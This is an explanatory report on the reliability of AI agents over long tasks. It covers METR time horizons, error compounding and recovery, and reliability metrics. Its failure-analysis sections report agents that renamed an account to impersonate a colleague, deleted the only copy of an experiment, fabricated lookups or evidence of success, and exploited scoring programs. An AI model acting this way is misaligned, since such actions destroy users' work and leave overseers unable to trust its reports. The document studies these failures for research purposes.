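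Sheasha (2026) acknowledges in Meta's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that letting the company's personal AI agent run unattended during development "didn't always work out as planned" and that it will still make mistakes. Other businesses can also limit what a personal agent does, even if its user allows more. For example, the restaurant-booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

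No single autonomy level fits either product. The user is close to an observer (level 5) while a dot watches for price changes, and an approver (level 4) when it is about to buy something. Sherwood News reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had already trained an earlier agent to ask before buying anything. That agent worked only when a user started it, whereas a dot can find work for itself. Dots may also come to need less approval, since Steele reports that OpenAI aims to give the agents more control over purchases.

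### Teams that run for weeks

Some teams of agents work for much longer than any turn in Claude Code. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had spent 24 days producing a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. According to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, the work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

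A similar project two months earlier better shows how such a team works. Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The run lasted from 7 to 17 August, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The agents proved 30,300 theorems along the way, or about 2,750 a day, which is far too many for one person to approve individually. The project's platform divides the work into "missions" that people and agents can tackle in parallel, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build it. The platform also tracks which theorems depend on which others.

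Lean does much of the checking that a human approver would otherwise do. When it rejects a faulty proof, the agents lose only time and computing power before they try again. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem they wanted to prove. Few everyday errands have such a checker; for example, no program can certify that Thursday was the right day for a parcel delivery. Axiom's whole project lasted 24 days, but the agents did not work without human help for that long, because the company's staff were directing the work.

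## How long a task can a software agent finish unaided?

The most widely used measure is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent finishes with a stated probability. An agent's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon. By November 2026, the strongest models had reached a 50% horizon of about a working week on software tasks with clear instructions and a checkable result.

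A horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they look up fewer things and often write code in one go.

METR chose to measure a task's length by how long it takes people because that time turned out to predict agents' success well. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), models at the time almost always succeeded on tasks that took people a few minutes and rarely succeeded on tasks that took many hours. METR attributes this to agents having more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step.

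### From timed people to a horizon

METR's January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest only require looking up a fact, and the longest take a person more than eight hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. The professionals have about five years' experience on average, but they have never seen the project before, and someone who knew the code could be much quicker.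 METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer.

METR first chooses a suitable scaffold using a small, separate set of tasks. The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR staff afterwards look for runs in which it exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work. The scaffold can affect the measured horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of 94 minutes on one testing system and 78 minutes on another when METR ran the same tasks on both.

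The last step is to fit a curve to all these successes and failures. METR uses a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of success, $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $P$ is one half. The logarithms have base 2, so each doubling of the task length divides the odds of success by the same factor, which is about 1.8 when $\beta = 0.6$.

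A long task has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes can understand.

### What a 40-hour horizon implies for shorter tasks

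If an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6, its log-odds of success rise by 0.6 each time the task length halves. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 halvings, so the 80% horizon is about 8 hours. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, which requires nearly 7.7 halvings and reduces the horizon to about 12 minutes.

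| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 80% |
| 2 hours | 93% |
| 12 minutes | 99% |

The slope is realistic. METR's report, as cited by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures imply a slope of a little under 0.6.

METR does not measure the 99% horizon, so the 12-minute figure is only a prediction from the curve. Measuring it would require many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. If one task in fifty has a broken scoring program, no agent can reach 99%. The lack of a measurement is a serious gap for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, since a 20% failure rate is tolerable for draft code but not for payments.

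The 50% figure is also an average across tasks. For most tasks near the horizon, an agent's success depends more on which task it gets than on luck. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From minutes to a working week

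METR published its first horizons in March 2025 and recalculated many of them in January 2026, after enlarging its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The table gives both versions for some of the retested models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, old tasks | 50% horizon, new tasks | Confidence interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | 4 min | 2 min to 7 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
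| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

GPT-5's measured horizon grew by more than half with the new tasks, although the model had not changed. The measured rate of progress also depends on the tasks. For models released since 2023, the longest horizon doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. For models released since 2024, it doubled every 109 days on the old tasks and every 89 days on the new ones. From 2019 to 2025 as a whole, it doubled about every seven months.

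Early in 2026 the best models jumped ahead of the long-run trend. In the post *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that forecasts made just a month earlier already seemed "much too conservative". By May the test was running out of hard tasks, and METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

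METR's update of 20 November 2026 was partly a response to this problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for abilities that could speed up AI research. The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

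The two figures fit the earlier measurements. Doubling Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes every 3.6 months gives 37 to 54 hours after ten to twelve months. That doubling time is about 110 days, which is between METR's earlier estimates of 89 and 131 days. The update is therefore good evidence that fast growth has continued, but hardly any evidence that it has sped up.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

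The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption in October 2026 on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced $\log_2 t$ in the formula with a flexible curve $f(\log_2 t)$ fitted to the data. The revised formula predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the original did.

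The curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an agent than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This changes the early history more than the recent results. GPT-4's horizon lies in the flat stretch, so small gains in ability may account for some of the apparent progress just after it. Every model in the table from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards has a horizon above that stretch, where human time tracks difficulty much better. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. The method doesn't use release dates to fit the curves, so it can't have built in the trend.

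Errors in the human times are a bigger worry for long tasks. METR had no usable timed attempts for 29% of the tasks, so it relied on an expert's estimate instead. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another. A 40-hour horizon could then be 17 hours or 92 hours.

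The known biases also affect the horizons in opposite directions. METR leaves out failed human attempts, and accounting for them raises the horizons by 28–47%. But METR thinks its human completion times are probably too long, because the people it hires lack the context that professionals have in their own jobs. Correcting for that would lower the horizons.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that changes all task times by the same factor raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. However, METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would affect long tasks more than short ones and could change the slope. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this. The horizon is thus better for comparing models and tracking the pace of progress than for estimating how many hours of work an agent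 can take over.

### Work that a program can't mark

A program can score the results of almost all the tasks in METR's older set, but much ordinary work can't be scored this way. METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks and succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result. For example, code may pass its tests, but a colleague would still reject it if nobody else could maintain it.

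The November update covered tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed a new evaluation of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

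The accounts of the evaluation-design task don't quite agree. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, but Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Either way, the models have improved at the task but are still not dependable at it.

One likely cause is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of whether an attempt succeeded. A computer can supply that signal in seconds for coding and mathematics, but a researcher may wait months to find out whether a new line of research was worth choosing. Slow feedback also makes progress hard to measure, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The scale in hours doesn't help much here, because a person may need only an afternoon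 to design an evaluation but years of experience to design a good one.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar result when it tested six models on real tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability. A test like this can show whether someone could use an agent's work as it stands, but the result applies to one employer's tasks and standards.

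### How agents do on OpenAI's own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers actually give to agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6 should finish 88–93% of tasks as long as these. If agents at OpenAI finish 46%, their 50% horizon on this work is probably between two and three hours, or about a fifteenth of a working week. The comparison is rough, because the agents in use may not match the models METR tested and nobody has published a slope for OpenAI's tasks, but no plausible slope would explain the gap between about 90% and 46%.

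The kind of work matters at least as much as its length, so a single time horizon for "research" would hide large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, a task would have to be about one-sixteenth as long for an agent's success rate to rise from 25% to 79%.

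Two months earlier OpenAI had announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October figures are consistent with this, but they show that the longest task an agent has finished is a poor guide to what it can typically finish. An agent can complete some tasks of several days and still fail at half of those that take an afternoon.

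These success rates are the best guide to what a research team could delegate today, because the tasks come from real work and include the unclear instructions and old code that METR leaves out. They are less suitable for comparing models over time, because the tasks change from month to month. OpenAI notes that its agents are handling increasingly complex ones. Some tasks may also be impossible to succeed at, because an experiment can rest on a wrong idea, whereas people have completed most of the tasks in METR's suite.

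### Naam's claim that the charts are wrong

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam compares benchmark horizons at 80% success with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The ratios rise to 133 and 177 when the benchmark horizon used is 26.7 hours, an estimate for the best models as of 1 September. These larger ratios imply that agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google.

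The benchmark horizons in this comparison are extrapolations, not METR's measurements. Naam estimates them from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index does not measure how long tasks take people, so converting its scores into horizons depends on how the two measures were related for earlier models. The estimate of 26.7 hours is also well above the 16 hours at which METR stopped trusting its older tasks. Another weakness of the ratios of 133 and 177 is that they compare the estimated frontier with agents at companies that may not have had the leading model.

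The central point holds despite these objections. OpenAI's 46% shows a large gap even without a conversion from Epoch's index, and METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Naam acknowledges that METR understands the gap and is trying to narrow it. The ratios are most useful as a warning to forecasters who assume that an agent with a 40-hour horizon can replace 40 hours of someone's job, but they can't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

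Naam also claims that workplace horizons are growing much more slowly than the charts predict, which would matter more for forecasts than a constant gap. At OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew far less between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The 50% horizon, however, may have grown at nearly the predicted rate. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, a rise in success rate from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length corresponds to 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months, which is close to METR's figure of 3.6 months. That calculation assumes that the mix of tasks and the slope stayed the same.

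If both results hold, the length of task that agents at OpenAI can complete about half the time is growing nearly as fast as METR reports, while the length they can complete 80% of the time is growing much more slowly. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow the same trend as the 50% horizon. That has been true at 80% on its own tasks, but OpenAI's data give some reason to doubt it for everyday research work.

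## What must an agent be able to do to get through many steps?

An agent gets through many steps by making few errors and repairing most of them. Without repairs, $n$ steps that each succeed with probability $p$ all succeed with probability $p^n$, as in the earlier example of the robot system Thea. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time.

Now suppose the agent catches and repairs a share $r$ of its errors. A step comes out right if the agent gets it right at once or repairs it afterwards, so the rate per step becomes

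$$p' = p + (1-p)\,r$$

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p = 0.99$ and repairs each error with probability $r = 0.9$, its success rate per step is 99.9%, and it completes the 100-step task 90% of the time. Repairing nine in ten errors therefore helps as much as making 90% fewer errors.

The number of steps in a task depends on what counts as a step, since an agent can put a hundred independent commands into one script and run them in a single turn. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, distinguish a task's work, the number of operations, from its depth, the number of turns that must wait for the previous turn's output. To estimate depth, they tell an agent how many turns it may take and look for the smallest limit under which it still passes. Of the solved tasks in four machine-written test sets, 94% needed at most three turns.

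A later set contained 105 deeper tasks, most of them with six segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best of six current models, passed 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. At those rates, they would pass all six segments of a task 47% and 16% of the time, respectively.

### Where the formulas fail

Both formulas assume that errors are independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs and found that errors cluster. In software engineering, agents got 3% of steps wrong after a correct step, but 40% after a wrong one. In computer use, where agents worked in a terminal, the figures were 5% and 58%. Some of this clustering may reflect the mix of tasks, since a hard task can produce a string of errors even if none causes the next.

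When errors cluster, an agent that has gone wrong is likely to stay wrong, but more runs contain no errors at all. The software figures imply that just under 5% of all steps are wrong. If those errors were independent, about 25% of 28-step runs would be error-free, but with this much clustering the share is about 43%.

The repair share $r$ also varies by type of task. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of the software engineering tasks but only 19% of the computer-use tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback, because a failing test exposes an error the agent missed. With these shares as rough values of $r$, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step task 76% of the time in software engineering and 44% of the time in computer use.

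For an irreversible error, $r$ is zero. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The run still counted as solved, so neither formula covers this kind of damage.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of compounding to METR's time horizons. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. An agent with a 50% horizon of $h$ then completes a task of length $t$ with probability

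$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 50% horizon, $h$, works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The horizon at success rate $q$ is $h \ln q / \ln 0.5$, so the 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it.

METR's logistic curve is less favourable for short tasks and more favourable for long ones. The table assumes a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

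| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an 80-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 25% |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 8 hours | 12 minutes | 35% |
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 35% |

In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons. That is closer to the logistic curve's factor of five than to Ord's factor of three.

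The last row of the table comes from *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in which Ord stopped assuming a constant failure rate in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. The curve's extra parameter, $k$, equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is below 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated $k$ at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. The logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but in Hamilton's fits the Weibull put the 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the logistic figure. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

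The failure rate may only appear to fall as a task goes on. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance for each hour of a hard one. Its failure rate is constant within each task. The agent completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. That is more than the 49% (70% squared) expected if all tasks were equally difficult, because most of the two-hour tasks it completes are easy.

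Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a logistic curve as shallow as the one in the table is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for most of the difference. A second small model showed a larger drop. If stronger agents behave the same way, $p$ depends on the length of the task, and multiplying success rates measured on short tasks will overestimate success on long ones.

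### Long execution when the plan is given

An agent can fail a long task even if it knows exactly what to do. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error.

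To find out why, the team edited the record of earlier turns. With a fully correct record, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the team inserted, the worse the models did, apparently because they continued the pattern of errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Larger models without reasoning showed it too, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not.

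"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. At a constant error rate, that would be about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude. Both models would look almost perfect on a short test, so the difference between them would seem negligible, which is the illusion in the title.

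A scaffold can extend the run much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, and which takes just over a million moves with 20 disks. Their system gave every move to a fresh model call and sampled answers until one led by $k$ votes. If one wrong answer competes with the right one, the vote is correct with probability

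$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If each vote is correct with probability $p = 0.99$, requiring a lead of three votes at each step would solve the whole puzzle about 34% of the time, and requiring a lead of four would solve it about 99% of the time. The method works only when the steps are known in advance and the errors are mostly unrelated. Voting can't help if every sample starts from the same false assumption.

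Newer models fail mostly on harder steps rather than trivial ones. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event causes the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-stage scenes was roughly a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score dropped much less when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Reasoning may stop a model from copying its past mistakes, but errors already in a file remain until something corrects them.

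### Where errors enter

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026), a trajectory study, describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

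In this run, the agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside it: renaming the account and sending the misdirected message. Nobody reversed either one. These two actions decided the outcome, but a step count weights all 98 equally. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have restored the account name.

That run is an example from another collection, and the study's main results come from 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, Claude read the whole trajectory and identified the earliest fault that led to the failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, this fault typically occurred 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information, 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a look-up the agent never did, and 11% were misread or dropped observations.

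Nobody systematically checked Claude's labels. In the larger collection, people had separately marked the decisive error in each run, and Claude's label was within one step of theirs 59% of the time. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that errors enter early, since human annotators made the final decision on every label. In 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the median run lasted 27 steps. These agents used models from 2025, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

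### Reading the current state

After each action, the agent has to work out the current state of its environment from the result. In one of the coding runs, an agent based on GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder and discovered the mistake only at step 23, when another command returned an error.

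False premises of this kind caused 31% of the decisive errors, more than any other cause. Missing knowledge of a subject or tool caused 24%. The agent could have avoided the folder mistake by printing the name of the current folder, a quick check that changes nothing. Such checks are most useful before a long stretch of work that depends on the answer.

### Planning and replanning

A plan puts steps in order and shows which ones depend on others. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the most common single mistake was a strategy that could not solve the task. Reasoning and planning errors were the first mistake in 46% of the runs that went wrong.

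An agent does not necessarily need a separate planning stage. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), giving frontier models a list of subtasks from an extra planning call took more time and worked no better than letting them plan as they acted. Long research projects are harder than short ones. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a strong model solved most short research campaigns but only 8 of 14 with eight stages, while an ideal reference solver solved 13 of 14.

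Replanning often fails because the agent changes its next action but keeps the belief that caused the error. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that in 24% of failed runs, once recovery was no longer possible, the agent mainly tried to repair the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of all the steps wasted after that point. After several failed repairs, an agent should question its diagnosis before trying another repair.

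### Choosing and using tools

An agent has to pick a suitable tool, give it the right inputs and interpret the result. Invalid and repeated commands are common, but many result from an earlier mistake. Rahman and colleagues classed only 35% of faulty actions as new errors, compared with 75% of faults that involved wrong assumptions about tools and their environment. Some tools also report success when given bad inputs. Wang, Wen and colleagues found agents passing such tools placeholder text, such as a made-up file path.

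Huang and colleagues built tasks that test whether an agent can adapt to unfamiliar software. Each segment includes a step where the usual method goes wrong, for example because of a default setting in the installed version. The instructions don't mention the problem, so the agent has to run something, read the output and change its approach. Of the 90 tasks that all six models attempted, 29 were not solved by any model.

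### Keeping track of what was done

The scaffold stores the history, but the model still has to find the relevant part of it and recognise when it is out of date. Otherwise the agent may repeat work or rely on something that is no longer true. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) counted repeated commands in the first 40 steps of long runs. It found that 50% of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 28% of GPT-6 Astra's. Some repetition is useful, such as running a test again after a change, but the drop suggests that newer models waste fewer steps.

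*Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (Wang and Li, 2026) separates three abilities that help an agent get through many steps: remembering a fact, searching for a hidden one and updating one that has changed. Putting a lipstick in a bag takes few actions, but the agent may first have to search several drawers, and somebody may move the lipstick in the meantime. Wang and Li tested 15 models on 588 household tasks. The models received written descriptions of what was visible, so the results don't depend on how well a robot sees or moves. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 78% of the tasks at tables and 83% of those that involved moving between rooms. It still took redundant actions, sometimes stopped too early and was slow to recover after a change.

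A longer memory does not always help an agent. In *Embo-Harness*, removing old observations saved time and left performance about the same, which fits Zhao's finding that extra input can lower accuracy. But an agent that discards a confirmation number may submit the same request twice, so a scaffold needs to keep a durable record of completed actions even if it drops most of the history.

### Noticing and undoing an error

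Errors are normal in successful runs. According to Zhao, Li and colleagues, the agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful coding runs. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but the agent responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents without such a signal noticed their first mistake only about one time in seven. Even agents that have evidence of a mistake may not act on it. In 72% of the failures that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

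An agent must then remove the error's effects as well as its cause. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failures, and that in 56 the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or instructions again.

A separate checker can help. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes in trajectories. Success on a set of terminal tasks rose from 82% to 90% when Scout chose the best of several finished attempts. This works in a sandbox, where an agent can discard bad attempts, but it would not work for the parcel errand, because the carrier accepts only one redelivery request.

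### Knowing when to ask

An agent should ask for information it needs but can't find or safely assume. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests this with coding and database tasks that have missing, ambiguous or contradictory details. The agent discovers these gaps only as it works, so it can't ask about everything at the start. Frontier models did well with complete information, but none achieved more than a fraction of that performance when they had to decide whether to ask.

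Some models acted confidently on a wrong belief and never detected that it was wrong. Others recognised their uncertainty but still made the error, or asked questions too broad to resolve it. Training helped a mid-sized model ask better questions and complete more tasks, and the gains carried over between coding and database tasks. This suggests that asking good questions is a general skill that developers can train.

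An agent can also ask too many questions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counts two errors when a fault blocks a coding agent: continuing after the evidence shows that the obstacle will remain, and handing over a problem that the agent could have solved. The agent that renamed its account made a different mistake. It was right to ask, but it asked the wrong person and never checked who had received the message.

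### Checking that the task is finished

The last step of a run is a poor guide to whether the task succeeded. Rahman and colleagues found that 84% of the failed software engineering and computer-use runs they studied ended on a step that looked correct. Zhao, Li and colleagues found fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed coding runs. Most of the fabrication began at or after the point where the agent could no longer recover, so a claim of success late in a troubled run is especially suspect.

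A good check compares the result with the original request. Zhao, Li and colleagues had a second model judge whether unfinished runs were already beyond recovery. It caught 18% of the unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name and 29% when also given the main requirements. For runs in which the agent had ignored a requirement, adding the requirements raised the share caught from 3% to 22%.

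The check should also look at the outside world, not just the agent's account of it. Huang and colleagues test a repaired service by having another program request an answer from it, and their final check rechecks the results of all earlier segments. For the parcel, the equivalent is to open the carrier's page again and confirm the address, date and request number.

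## Does an agent that succeeds once succeed again?

An agent that succeeds at a task once may fail the next time, and a user can't work out how likely that is from the agent's average success rate. Suppose two agents both average 90%. Agent A always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, while agent B has a 90% chance of succeeding on each run of any task. If a task is picked at random and run eight times, agent A has a 90% chance of succeeding every time, and agent B has a chance of $0.9^8$, or 43%.

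Researchers call the chance of succeeding in all $k$ attempts $\text{pass}^k$, and the chance of succeeding at least once $\text{pass@}k$. With $T$ tasks and a success probability of $p_t$ on task $t$,

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_t^{\,k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right]$$

A third measure, outcome consistency, is the mean of $(2p_t-1)^2$. A task contributes 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half the runs succeed.

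| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight runs | 90% | almost 100% |
| Eight successes in eight runs | 90% | 43% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

Agent B is better when a program can check several attempts and keep one that works. Agent A is better for an airline that gets the same refund request from many customers. Once users know which task Agent A can't do, they can give that task to a person. The two agents are equally good for someone who runs each task only once and knows nothing about it beforehand.

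### Twelve metrics instead of one

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of these differences. The Princeton University team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. It took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and split them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1 (best).

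| Dimension | Metric | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of $(2p_t-1)^2$ |
| | Mix of actions | How similar the runs are in the types of action used |
| | Order of actions | How similar the runs are in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools, divided by normal accuracy |
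| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Instructions | Accuracy with rephrased instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether, for example, 80% confidence goes with 80% success |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a success had a higher confidence rating than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome |
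| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability.

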